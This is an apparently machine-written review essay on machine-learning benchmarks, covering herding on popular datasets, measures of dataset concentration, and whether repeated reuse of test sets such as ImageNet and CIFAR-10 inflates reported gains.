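A public dataset makes some questions much cheaper to study than others. Woods imagines a graduate student, Grace, who can't pay for new data and so works on problems somebody else has already defined, while Irene, a data scientist in industry, can change both the data and the question. *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning* (Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers cited just three resources 26,000 times in 2023: the image collections ImageNet and MS COCO, and OpenAI Gym, a set of practice environments for programs that learn by trial and error.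 In his commentary on Donoho, Recht himself describes the field as a search that "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible" and ignores the rest.

That may be a sensible way to allocate effort. If researchers can improve steadily on one problem and nobody knows how to begin on another, working on the first could do more good. A benchmark may also bring newcomers into the field without taking anyone away from neighbouring problems.

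To test whether benchmarks draw researchers away from other problems, one could compare pairs of similar problems where only one got a public benchmark, for an accidental reason such as a legal obstacle to releasing data for the other. If researchers then left the problem without a benchmark to work on the one that had it, that would be good evidence of displacement, but growth on the benchmarked problem alone would not be enough.

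### New methods against tuned baselines

The critics' best argument about methods is that a new idea starts at a disadvantage against an established baseline, the existing method it has to beat. Over the years, researchers have adjusted the baseline's settings, improved its training recipe and written fast software for it. Lotfi and colleagues point out that someone with a new approach must repeat much of this work just to be comparable.

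Suppose the leading method for telling cats from dogs scores 92%, and four of those points come from five years of tuning. A new method scores 90% with no tuning, two points more than the leader scored before tuning. Anyone who relied on the leaderboard would still drop the new method, because it ranks below the leader.

Tuning can also favour new methods. Woods cites a 2018 study by Melis and colleagues in which an older design for language models, properly tuned, beat newer ones that earlier papers had reported as superior. The inventors of the newer designs had apparently tuned the old one too little. Whichever method gets more tuning has the advantage, and an author who needs a record score has good reason to tune their own method more.

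Companies have a further reason to stay with what works. A principal scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation is the path of least resistance, because some improvement is guaranteed, while an intellectual breakthrough is unpredictable. But a company might reason that way even without a leaderboard, since customers also pay for better performance.

Defenders can reply that benchmarks have overturned favoured approaches. John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's winning speech system in the 1980s, recalled that linguists had dismissed its statistical approach as "dumb engineering". That dismissal became untenable only after a public contest. Similarly, the neural network that won ImageNet in 2012 had almost the same design as one from 1989, but it was larger and trained on graphics chips.

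These cases fit the critics' argument better than they first appear to. Both winners were old ideas that had become practical with more data and computing. Lotfi and colleagues say much the same about machine translation, where neural methods won on benchmarks only after the surrounding technology had advanced enough. A benchmark can revive interest in an unfashionable method once the method is good enough to win, but a method that needs ten more years of work has to be funded for reasons other than its benchmark results.

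Two experiments could test this part of the critics' case. Researchers could give old and new methods equal tuning budgets and see how often the ranking changes. They could also show the current best score to some teams and withhold it from others, then compare how much each group's methods differ from the leading one. If the rankings rarely changed and both groups made similar choices, the critics' case on this point would be much weaker.

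### The cost of taking part

Downloading a dataset is free, but setting a record on it may be very expensive, so Donoho's evidence that challenges attract outsiders is compatible with the critics' evidence that large companies dominate. Koch and Peterson estimate that training the largest version of Llama 2, a language model Meta released in 2023, cost one to two million dollars, far more than academic researchers can afford.

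In *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026), Jairo Diaz-Rodriguez adds that large laboratories can have one team run huge experiments while another proves theorems. Reviewers then come to expect both from everybody. He calls the result a "complexity premium", meaning that reviewers take size and intricacy as signs of depth. Hardt accepts several complaints in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, and he is particularly drawn to the one about industry's advantage.

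This would matter for exploration as well as fairness if the people who can't afford to compete have different ideas. Lotfi and colleagues cite Wu, Wang and Evans, who analyzed 65 million papers, patents and other works and found that small teams more often disrupt an existing line of research, while large teams more often develop it. The analysis covers science and technology as a whole. It doesn't show that benchmarks drove small teams out of machine learning, or that a small team would become less original if it grew.

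Because computing is expensive, rich laboratories would also have an advantage under other kinds of evaluation, provided people value what large models can do. To isolate the effect of benchmarks, researchers could compare contests that limit computing with similar contests that don't. The critics would expect small groups to stay longer in the limited contests and to contribute a wider range of methods. If small groups left both kinds of contest at the same rate, high industry salaries or the general price of computing would better explain why they leave.

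### What reviewers accept

Koch and Peterson argue that a record benchmark score gradually became necessary, though not sufficient, for publication at the main machine-learning venues. Rolnick and colleagues describe how reviewers respond to methods built for particular uses, such as mapping crops from satellite images. Reviewers ask for results on ImageNet, although a method that works well on satellite images may work poorly on photographs of dogs, and vice versa. They dismiss whole fields, such as agriculture or ecology, as niche. They call a method too simple even when it beats more complicated ones, or assume that somebody would already have done it if it worked so well.

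Only the demand for familiar benchmarks is clearly about benchmarks. The other objections show that peer review has biases of its own. A reviewer who rejects a method as too simple after it has beaten more complicated ones is, if anything, giving the score too little weight. Rolnick and colleagues say that on many satellite problems, a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees, outperforms highly regarded neural networks. A reviewer who cared only about accuracy on the task would have to accept the random forest.

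In Lotfi and colleagues' more careful version of the complaint, reviewers are short of time, so they rely on what they can check quickly, such as a score. Three reviewers' mistakes partly cancel out if they are unrelated, but reviewers who all take the same shortcut make the same mistake. Adding a fourth reviewer with the same habit won't help.

Critics of shared benchmarks illustrate the danger of herding with the 2014 paper "Generative Adversarial Nets", which introduced a method in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The paper did not claim to produce better images than existing methods, and one reviewer doubted that it was strong enough for the conference. The conference accepted it anyway, and it became one of the most cited works in machine learning. The example shows a reviewer's hesitation, but it equally shows a major conference publishing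 an idea that made no claim to beat existing methods.

Editors could test this mechanism directly by sending some reviewers a version of a paper that reports a new record and others a version that falls just short, then comparing their recommendations. This would measure how much a record matters to reviewers. Showing that the field loses ideas would take longer, because rejected authors may publish their ideas elsewhere and keep working on them.

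### Proposed remedies

Most of the proposals keep benchmarks and add other ways to succeed. Lotfi and colleagues suggest that conferences score papers under several regimes at once, such as one list for novelty and another for performance, and accept the best from each. A strange idea with a mediocre performance score could then get in even if averaging its two marks would have led to rejection. They also suggest drawing lots among papers of nearly equal merit, as some research funders already do with grant applications. Random choice would at least stop a shared bias from deciding all the close cases the same way.

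They also want protected venues for work that can't yet be ranked. Such work would still have to excel at something, such as rigour or conceptual clarity. The protection would be temporary, and organisers would track what came of it. They admit that nobody can reliably tell a neglected idea from one that deserves neglect. In their view, the result will be "some inefficiency" if they are wrong, but if they are right, the field may be throwing away what it most needs. This somewhat understates the downside, because money and reviewers' time spent on protected work are not available for other research, some of which would also be exploratory.

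A few venues already work partly this way. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a journal, judges papers by correctness and significance instead of requiring novelty or a better score. Woods wanted machine learning to copy a computer-security conference's track for papers that make sense of existing work. Rolnick and colleagues welcome special tracks for applied work but worry about isolating it. If papers on ecology appear only at ecology workshops, other machine-learning researchers won't find ideas there to reuse.

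Rolnick and colleagues want more research led by applications, with the users of a system helping to decide what counts as success. Someone mapping land use across a continent needs a method that takes little computing power, while someone counting animals from photographs needs to know how uncertain each identification is. A conventional benchmark might treat both as image classification and report accuracy. They argue that solving particular problems also yields general methods. Their example, which is another case of exaptation although they don't use the word, is the Fourier neural operator. Researchers developed it for the equations of fluid flow and now use it for climate data and the properties of materials.

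In 2012, Wagstaff called for practical goals, such as saving $100 million through better decisions and cutting computer break-ins by 50%. But such achievements are hard to compare. If researchers measured one method in dollars saved and another in lives saved, they would learn more about how useful their field is but have less evidence about which method to try next.

Diaz-Rodriguez's remedy, proposed in *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, is to judge a paper by its idea. A researcher would state how some mechanism works, predict a visible pattern that it should cause in a real model (its "signature"), and design an experiment to look for that pattern. His worked example is the idea that a language model sticks more closely to a topic as the prompt gets longer. To test this, a researcher would take passages from 200 private documents, vary their length from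 10 to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), and measure how similar each model's continuation is to its prompt. The control would be the same test on an older kind of network that lacks the proposed mechanism. The experiment does not require a record score, and a small laboratory could afford it.

He considers the objection that researchers may design such tests, perhaps unconsciously, to confirm what they already believe. He replies that clear predictions and controls can make the tests as rigorous as a benchmark. Predictions and controls would help, but they don't replace the advantage of a benchmark, where somebody else usually chose the test. Perhaps a second laboratory could design the experiment after the first publishes its prediction.

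None of these papers reports a trial of its proposed remedy. Diaz-Rodriguez's case study is explicitly hypothetical, and Rolnick and colleagues argue from examples. People do submit work to the existing journals and tracks, but that doesn't show that the field explores more because of them. The lottery would be the easiest proposal to evaluate. If a conference drew lots among borderline papers that set no record, chance alone would determine which were accepted. Five or ten years later, the organisers could compare how often other researchers had built on the accepted and rejected papers, particularly by putting their ideas to new uses.

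## How concentrated dataset use is

Most counts suggest that research is concentrated on a few datasets, as it would be if benchmarks caused herding. But the counts measure different things, and they can't show whether methods have become less varied, since researchers can test hundreds of different methods on one dataset.

### The Gini coefficient

Two of the largest studies report a Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality. If n datasets have x₁ to xₙ uses, and the average is x̄, then

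G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

The numerator adds up the difference in use between every pair of datasets. G is 0 when all datasets are used equally and approaches 1 when one of many datasets accounts for nearly all use.

Suppose 40 papers each use one of four datasets. If every dataset gets ten papers, all the differences are zero, and so is G. If one dataset gets 37 papers and the others get 1 each, it differs from each of them by 36. The formula counts every pair twice, so the numerator is 2 × 3 × 36 = 216. The denominator is 2 × 4² × 10 = 320, so G is 0.675.

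With only four datasets, G can't exceed 0.75, even if one of them gets all 40 papers. Koch and colleagues correct for this by multiplying G by n/(n − 1). The correction raises G from 0.675 to 0.90 in the example, but it changes G very little when there are hundreds of datasets. For comparison, they quote Gini coefficients for income of about 0.25 for Slovenia, 0.41 for the United States and 0.63 for South Africa.

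A rising Gini coefficient (G) doesn't always mean that researchers are crowding onto fewer datasets. If four datasets have ten papers each, G is 0. If researchers then release four more datasets that attract one paper each, G rises to 0.41 because the new datasets get so little use. But the original four are still used equally, and their combined share of use has fallen from 100% to 91%.

### Papers with Code, 2015 to 2020

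Koch and colleagues took their data from Papers with Code, a website that linked machine-learning papers to their code, datasets and scores. Contributors added tasks and datasets by hand, and software then searched for other papers that mentioned them. In June 2021 the site listed 4,384 datasets and linked them to 60,647 papers.

Some of those connections were spurious, because the software could link a paper to a dataset just for containing the dataset's name. The researchers therefore counted a use only if the paper and the dataset had a task in common. They also restricted their main analysis to 133 of the larger task communities, which are groups of papers on one problem, such as sentiment analysis or face recognition. This left 26,691 papers and 2,063 datasets, with 49,008 uses between them.

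They then calculated a Gini coefficient for each community in each year, leaving out years with fewer than ten papers. By 2020 the median was 0.60, close to South Africa's figure for income. Using a statistical model that adjusted for each community's size, its age and any lasting differences between communities, they estimated that the coefficient rose by about 0.11 between 2015 and 2020.

Concentration grew more slowly in language research than elsewhere, and whether it grew at all depended on how the researchers set up the model. They suggest that language communities may be large enough to sustain their own datasets, or that text may be easier to collect and label than other data.

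Koch and colleagues interpret the overall trend as growing concentration on "fewer and fewer datasets". They found the same trend with a second measure, based on entropy, but adding four unpopular new datasets would affect that measure just as it affects the Gini coefficient. They also report that communities keep creating datasets that then get relatively little use, so some of the rise could come from a growing number of these datasets. The share of use that goes to each community's top three or four datasets each year would help settle this.

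The study also compared where datasets came from with where researchers used them. The table gives the figure for the median community in each group. "Methodology" covers general techniques, such as adapting a model trained on one problem to another.

| Communities | Share of use that went to datasets made for other tasks | Share of distinct datasets made for the community's own task |
|---|---|---|
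| All | 57.8% | 62.5% |
| Computer vision | 71.9% | 53.3% |
| Methodology | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| Language | 27.4% | 76.0% |

A typical vision community builds about half of its datasets for its own problem but does most of its testing on datasets built for other problems. In image generation, only 7.49% of papers used a dataset designed for that task.

Borrowing datasets from other tasks seems to be better evidence of herding than the Gini coefficient, because researchers often passed over data built for their own task. But the purpose-built data may have been limited or poor, and a large collection of photographs can serve many purposes. Researchers also sometimes add new labels to a borrowed dataset to suit the new task. Koch and colleagues themselves say that sharing datasets between tasks has been central to advances in method.

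Finally, they traced datasets to institutions, crediting each one to the institution of its paper's last author. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of 43,140 uses. When they relaxed their rule for counting a use, nine institutions were enough to account for more than half: Princeton, Stanford, Microsoft, AT&T, Max Planck, the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Google, New York University and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. One very popular dataset can put an institution on such a list, so the result doesn't show that these nine directed the field, though they could have influenced it. In face recognition, four of the eight leading datasets, together accounting for about a third of use, were funded only by companies, the US military or the Chinese government.

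Koch and colleagues offer two harmless reasons for concentration. Researchers have to work on a benchmark for a while to find out whether it measures anything useful. And some data, such as medical records or logs from self-driving cars, are available only to a few institutions.

### Datasets of the same age

Older datasets have had more time to gather users, which would produce unequal use even if researchers chose datasets at random. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, dealt with this by comparing datasets that had their first results on Papers with Code in 2018. The top 22% of these datasets in language, and the top 21% in vision, appeared in as many papers as the rest in their field combined.

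At this level of concentration, if 100 language datasets had 1,000 uses between them, the 22 most popular would average about 23 uses each, and the other 78 about six. Use would be clearly unequal, but quite a few datasets could still be popular. When Ott and colleagues included datasets of every age, just the top 10% in language and the top 5% in vision had as many uses as all the rest combined. Older datasets' head start probably explains part of the difference.

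They also compared 20 of the most popular datasets from 2018 with 20 of the least popular. Of the popular datasets, 35% came with their own leaderboard, but none of the unpopular ones did. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author at a leading university or company, compared with 20% of the unpopular ones. Launching a dataset as part of a competition made no detectable difference.

These comparisons are too small to be strong evidence, and they don't show why people chose the popular datasets. Researchers may copy famous laboratories, or those laboratories may make better datasets. A leaderboard may attract researchers because it shows what others are doing, or because it saves them from rerunning rival methods.

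### Later counts

Since then, researchers have counted dataset use in several narrower fields and on a much larger scale. Kohli, Feurer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Quantifying the Effect of Datasets for Benchmarking*, reviewed 30 recent papers on deep learning for tabular data and collected 187 datasets from them. Half of the datasets were more than 20 years old, and three-quarters dated from 2012 or earlier. The two most popular were Covertype (1998), used to predict forest type from map data, and Adult (1996), used to predict a person's income from census data.

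This is stronger evidence that the field relies on old data than that it concentrates on a few datasets. Covertype appeared in 12 of the 26 collections the review analysed, and Adult in 10, but only 15 of the 187 datasets appeared in four or more collections. A paper typically used between two and ten datasets for its main comparison, so authors have plenty of choice, and that choice affects how methods rank. When Kohli and colleagues sorted the datasets by age and ranked 11 methods on ten datasets at a time, the ranking kept changing.

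*Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) examined 517 papers on recommender systems, which suggest films or products to people, and found 270 datasets. A few dominated, including several versions of MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, while 46.1% of the datasets appeared in only one paper.

Researchers outside the original teams couldn't get a large share of the datasets in the long tail, which explains some of that neglect. About 18% of the datasets belonged to companies that had never released them, and another 11% were no longer available for other reasons. Of the published links, about one in eight was dead.

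Mancino and colleagues also found that older research areas had settled on a few datasets, while work on recommendation with language models had not. Researchers on federated recommendation, which keeps each user's data on their own device, mostly tested their methods on MovieLens, although it wasn't designed for that purpose. But researchers who study short browsing sessions quickly adopted two datasets that suited their problem, so evidently people sometimes switch when a better-suited dataset appears. The survey drew its papers from 11 well-cited review articles, so it mostly covers work that experts already considered important.

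The most extreme figures concern downloads. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) analysed 554,300 datasets on Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and data. The top 1% accounted for 87.3% of all downloads to date and 81.7% of downloads in November 2025.

The lower figure for November doesn't mean that concentration is falling. The researchers picked the top 1% by total downloads, and a top 1% picked by November downloads would account for at least as large a share of that month's downloads. Downloads are also a poor measure of research use, because one automated program can fetch the same dataset a thousand times and many people upload files only for their own use.

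### The audit of 173,000 datasets

The largest count of dataset use in papers comes from *Cost Does Not Buy Impact*, an audit of about 173,000 AI datasets with data up to the end of 2025. The top 1% of datasets account for 42% of all uses, and the top 5% for 56%. Despite this concentration, the Gini coefficient is only 0.59, because the least-used three-quarters of datasets each get almost the same tiny amount of use. The bottom half share 19% of all uses, and the next quarter share 10%.

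Researchers have recently returned to older datasets, but their attention has become more concentrated on a small selection of them. The audit grouped datasets by release year and found that, in 2024 and 2025, the top 1% of each older group increased their share of the group's citations from about 22% to about 40%.

The audit also tested whether successful datasets enter topics that are already crowded. A language model turned each dataset's description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions got similar numbers. The audit then averaged each dataset's similarity to its 20 closest matches from earlier years, and treated a high average as a sign of a crowded topic.

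Heavily used datasets entered more crowded topics than little-used ones, but the difference was only about 0.2 standard deviations. In a random pair of one heavily used and one little-used dataset, the heavily used one entered the more crowded topic about 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The difference is statistically clear only because the sample is so large. It could also arise without imitation, because a crowded topic has more potential users.

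Datasets released before most of their closest neighbours were cited more than those released after most of theirs, but were not used more. The earlier datasets averaged 10.3 citations by the end of the year after their release, compared with 3.0 for the later ones. Papers used both groups about equally often, roughly once per dataset. The cut-off date may explain part of the citation gap, since a dataset from 2025 has had no time to acquire later neighbours or a second year of citations.

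The audit found almost no relationship between what a dataset cost to make and how much it was used. Datasets with ten times the estimated cost had only about 5% more citations, and expensive datasets got no more use than otherwise similar cheaper ones. This is at most weak evidence that researchers don't choose datasets for their quality, because a team can spend a great deal on data that nobody needs.

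### Gaps in the records

Papers with Code included only 59% of the 46,774 papers that Koch and colleagues checked from ten leading conferences between 2015 and 2020. The included papers had received 89% of the citations, so the missing ones were mostly obscure. If obscure papers tend to use obscure datasets, the site made the field look more concentrated than it was. Coverage also rose from 39% for 2015 papers to 69% for 2020 papers, which makes trends over those years harder to interpret.

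Ott and colleagues ran a stricter check of how many record-breaking scores Papers with Code included. They chose 20 datasets at random and sampled 365 papers that cited them, of which 14 reported a new record. At that rate, the 7,595 papers connected with those datasets would include about 291 record-setting papers. Papers with Code had 95, about a third. Because the estimate is based on only 14 papers, the true share could easily be a fifth or a half.

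Citations are an imperfect measure of how much a dataset is used. *LAND* (2026), a study of 423 datasets for neuromorphic computing (hardware and sensors modelled on the nervous system), notes that there are few direct ways to measure dataset use, so it relies on citations. It finds that most of each year's citations come from large review articles. Ott and colleagues found that only a small fraction of the papers citing a dataset reported results on it.

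Meta, which owned Papers with Code, closed it in July 2025, on the 24th or 25th according to *Papers with Code · Shutdown record* by CodeSOTA, a site that now tracks benchmark scores itself. According to Coursera's *papers with code*, the surviving archives contain nothing added since that month, and the old address leads to a Hugging Face page of currently popular papers. Niels, a member of Hugging Face's open-source team, has been rebuilding the site with AI agents that read papers and compile leaderboards. He began with high-impact papers, which helps find the best score on a benchmark but doesn't help measure concentration, because it leaves out the papers most likely to use unpopular datasets.

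Automated reading of ordinary papers is a more promising replacement. *ChatPD* (Xu, Ding and Wang, 2025) describes a system in which a language model reads a paper's title, abstract and passages about data, then lists the datasets the paper used. In tests, about 99% of the information the system extracted was correct, compared with about 83% for Papers with Code. The audit of 173,000 datasets draws on this system.

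The system is less accurate at recognising when two names refer to the same dataset, scoring about 0.88 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both false and missed matches. A missed match splits a popular dataset into two less popular ones, and may add an apparently obscure dataset to the list. The definition of a dataset matters even more. Xu and colleagues counted 4,224 datasets in 60,126 papers, while the audit counted about forty times as many datasets. Counting every small upload produces a long tail of neglected datasets.

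### Copying, quality and comparability

Even a perfect record of dataset use would not show why use is concentrated. Suppose two equally good datasets have one paper each, and every new author picks an earlier paper at random and uses the same dataset. In this process, known as a Pólya urn, every split of papers between the two datasets is equally likely in the long run. Half the time, one dataset ends up with more than three-quarters of the papers, purely because of which papers the early authors happened to copy.

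Researchers who knew nothing of each other's choices could produce the same split if one dataset were larger, cleaner or easier to download. The need for comparable results could also produce it. A researcher may believe that a little-known dataset suits her problem better, but use the popular one because her rivals have published scores only on that one. By the definition that Bikhchandani and Sharma use for investors, she is herding, since she would have chosen differently without knowing what others did. But the field may be better off for her choice, because it can compare her results with theirs.

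A few findings suggest that quality doesn't fully explain why dataset use is concentrated. Kohli and colleagues point out that Adult, German Credit and Diabetes have been retired or retracted and should no longer be used, yet each appeared in at least four of the collections they reviewed. In *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026), which covers 204 papers on educational data, one prize-winning dataset appeared in only one paper. Authors may keep using a retired dataset out of habit, or because they can compare their results with scores in older papers.

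Two of the eight leading face-recognition datasets in the study by Koch and colleagues have since been retracted. Researchers could easily learn more about why dataset use is concentrated by checking where users of such datasets went next. If they chose different replacements to suit their projects, that would suggest independent judgement. If nearly all of them moved to the next most popular dataset, copying or a desire for comparable results would be a more likely explanation.

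It would take experiments to tell whether researchers choose popular datasets because they copy each other or because they need comparable results. Hugging Face could hide download counts from a random half of its visitors. If those visitors chose a wider range of datasets than the others, the counts had been encouraging people to copy. A research group could also take 100 good but little-used datasets, run the leading methods on a random 50 and publish the scores. If those 50 gained users and the other 50 didn't, researchers had been avoiding them because there were no results to compare their own with. In that case, paying someone to produce baseline scores for neglected datasets might spread research out more than urging authors to be more adventurous.

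## Whether gains on a reused dataset are real

Researchers who use the same dataset also share its test set. Thousands of CIFAR-10 papers, for example, report scores on the same 10,000 images. Some methods may have scored best because they happened to suit those images, or because researchers spent years tuning the methods to fit them. Several groups have tested for this by scoring old models on new data.

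### Why theory predicted trouble

Suppose somebody fixes k models in advance and then scores them on n test examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that one model's measured accuracy misses its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of the k models misses by that much is at most k times as large. Setting this equal to δ, the risk we are willing to run, and solving for ε shows that with probability at least 1 − δ, all k measured accuracies lie within

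√(ln(2k/δ) / (2n))

of the truth. With 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one model and 2.6 points for 15,000 models. Testing thousands of models would therefore cost little, provided nobody used the earlier scores to choose the later models.

In practice everybody uses earlier test scores to guide later submissions, which makes the guarantee that a score reflects accuracy on new data much weaker. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with an attack that can raise a test score without any knowledge of the subject. Suppose the test has 10,000 photographs of cats and dogs. The attacker submits random guesses, each of which gets about 5,000 photographs right, give or take 50. She throws away the submissions that scored below half. The remaining ones were lucky, and on average they are right on about 50.4% of the photographs. She then labels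 every photograph by a majority vote of these lucky submissions.

Each vote is slightly more likely to be right than wrong on the test set, and these small advantages add up. After 1,000 random submissions, the majority vote scores about 57%. After 10,000 it scores about 71%, although it would do no better than chance on new photographs. With k submissions and n test examples, the possible error grows like √(k/n), up to a constant factor, so the guarantee is meaningless once there are as many submissions as test examples. Blum and Hardt simulated a contest with 12,000 hidden answers, of which 4,000 determined the public leaderboard. The attacker's leaderboard score improved steadily, while her score on the other 8,000 stayed near chance.

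Researchers working on CIFAR-10 keep the changes that raised their score and combine them, though some may have helped only by chance. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) warned that reusing data this way was already causing harm, and pointed to Kaggle contests, where scores on the reused test set often turned out to be inflated. Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the paper, later worked on several of the studies that found the danger to be small.

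### New test sets for old benchmarks

The most direct check is to build a second test set the same way as the first. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They drew 2,000 new pictures from the collection that had supplied CIFAR-10, and 10,000 from Flickr, the photo site behind ImageNet, from about the same years as the originals. They also followed the original labelling instructions. They then scored a decade of published models on the old and new pictures.

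Every model did worse on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The order of the models, however, hardly changed, as these ImageNet results show:

| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
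| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

Recht and colleagues split the fall in accuracy into three parts. The adaptivity gap is the drop caused by reusing the old test set, and the distribution gap is any drop caused by the new pictures being systematically harder. The rest is sampling error, which is about one point with 10,000 pictures and so can't explain a fall of 11 points.

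"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" compared older and newer models to tell the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap. Newer models came after more years of tuning on the old test set, so adaptive overfitting should have made them lose more accuracy on the new one, but they lost less. Each additional point of accuracy on the old ImageNet test set went with about 1.1 points on the new one, and for CIFAR-10 the figure was 1.7.

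That comparison depends on the scale, though. On CIFAR-10, the best model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the oldest method's rose from 14.4% to 26.9%. The best model lost fewer points of accuracy, but its error rate nearly tripled, while the oldest method's less than doubled. The order of the models doesn't depend on the scale, so it is the safer evidence.

Recht and colleagues also showed that a small change in how pictures are chosen can substantially affect a model's accuracy. They asked online workers to pick out the photographs that showed a given class, then used how often each one was picked to build three versions of the new ImageNet test set. In the version closest to the original, workers had picked the average photograph 73% of the time, and models scored about 12 points below their accuracy on the original test set. In the version with the most often picked photographs,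 models scored 2 points above their original accuracy. The labels in both versions were correct. An ImageNet accuracy of 80% is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will be right on somebody else's photographs.

This experiment could have missed one form of adaptive overfitting. If reuse had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, the models' ranking would have stayed the same, and the newer models' scores would have dropped no more than the older ones'. Recht and colleagues said that ruling this out would require a new test set drawn from exactly the same source as the old one.

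### Kaggle contests

Kaggle randomly divides the test data for each contest into a public part, which determines the leaderboard while the contest runs, and a private part, which decides the winner. Contestants get no feedback from the private part until the contest is over, so the difference between a model's public and private scores is a fairly clean measure of adaptive overfitting.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the public and private scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy. In most of these, the two scores differed by less than two points on average, and the private score was higher about as often as the public one. The most popular contest, with 35,247 submissions, showed almost no difference.

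Five of the 34 contests had larger gaps. In one of them, the organisers had not split the data at random. Another had only 90 public test examples, and a third had about 4,000 examples from just seven people. Roelofs and colleagues treated all five as special cases. This is debatable, because in theory, small test sets suffer most from reuse. But the gap shrank among the very best submissions in those contests, whereas tuning to the public score should have made it grow. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

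They did find hints of mild overfitting. Across all submissions, the public and private scores often differed by more than chance would explain. The differences were most noticeable among the top 10% of submissions and least noticeable among teams' first submissions, which were made before the teams had any scores to adapt to. But even among the top submissions, the differences were usually about a point or less.

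Kaggle contestants have a good reason not to overfit, since their score on a private test set decides who wins. Kaggle also limits how often they can submit. Researchers who publish results on CIFAR-10 have no private test set and no submission limit, so overfitting may be worse in published research than in the contests.

### When everybody tunes on the test set

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) examines an extreme form of dataset reuse, in which researchers use the test set to choose hyperparameters. These are settings chosen before training, such as how strongly each batch of examples changes the model. The textbook method is to choose them on a separate validation set and save the test set for the end. The paper lists well-known image and language projects in which researchers tuned on the same data they reported results on, often because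 the official test answers were secret.

They tested eight network designs on each of five benchmarks. For every design, they tried 30 random settings, then picked the best one by validation score and, separately, by test score. They repeated this 30 times with different splits of the data, training 36,000 models in all.

Choosing by test score raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, a small benchmark on whether one sentence follows from another. The best design was the same either way on all five benchmarks, and only two pairs of nearly tied designs changed places. But when one design was tuned on the test set and its rivals were not, 18 of the 40 designs overtook a rival that had been ahead of them.

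The ranking therefore holds if all teams overfit to a similar degree, but may not if one team tries much harder than the others. This helps explain how the scores on a popular benchmark could be too high while its ranking stayed sound. However, random search is a mild form of tuning, because it doesn't use earlier scores to guide later choices as a researcher would. Fregonara and colleagues note that Liao and colleagues, who reviewed evaluation failures in 2021, suggested overfitting may be worse in regression than in classification. None of these studies tested regression.

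Even when researchers use a validation set as intended, they may pick a setting that scores better on it but does worse on new data than one they had already found. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reanalysed earlier tuning experiments and found no sign of this in about 60% of searches.

### A dataset unlike ImageNet

Results on a close copy of ImageNet don't show whether the same methods would win on very different pictures. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built ImageNot, which matches ImageNet in size, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 pictures in each, but differs in almost every other way they could manage. ImageNet has 147 kinds of dog, while ImageNot's classes are arbitrary nouns that don't appear in ImageNet, such as "cleats" and "batter". People checked ImageNet's labels, but software chose ImageNot's pictures from the web by their captions alone, so many of ImageNot's labels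 are wrong. A network trained to tell which of the two datasets a picture came from was right 97% of the time.

Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine milestone designs from the history of ImageNet, from AlexNet in 2012 to designs of the early 2020s, from scratch on ImageNot. Since they knew what ranking to expect, they could have kept adjusting a model until it ranked where they expected. To prevent this, they set the same tuning budget for every design in advance and allowed changes only if a model failed to train at all.

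The nine designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy was lower, at roughly 40% to 60% instead of 57% to 85%. But the best design was about one and a half times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets, and the other designs' relative gains also matched closely, with a correlation of 0.99.

When Salaudeen and Hardt adapted models they had trained separately on ImageNet and ImageNot to CIFAR-10, the features learned from ImageNet were notably more useful. So ImageNet's careful labels seem to have mattered for training, but another large, varied dataset could have ranked these nine designs just as well.

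Salaudeen and Hardt used only nine model designs, chosen for their popularity and influence. ImageNot also resembles ImageNet, since both involve sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. Salaudeen and Hardt mention earlier work by Kornblith and colleagues in which the ranking of models on ImageNet did not fully hold on some smaller, older datasets, although accuracy on ImageNet was still strongly correlated with accuracy on those datasets.

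The ImageNet replication, the Kaggle study and ImageNot each have Recht or Hardt as an author. The experiment by Fregonara and colleagues at Delft is a useful check from a different group of researchers.

### Why reuse did so little harm

Blum and Hardt's explanation is that researchers pay attention mainly to records. They designed a leaderboard, the Ladder, that reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old record, so the contestant learns almost nothing.

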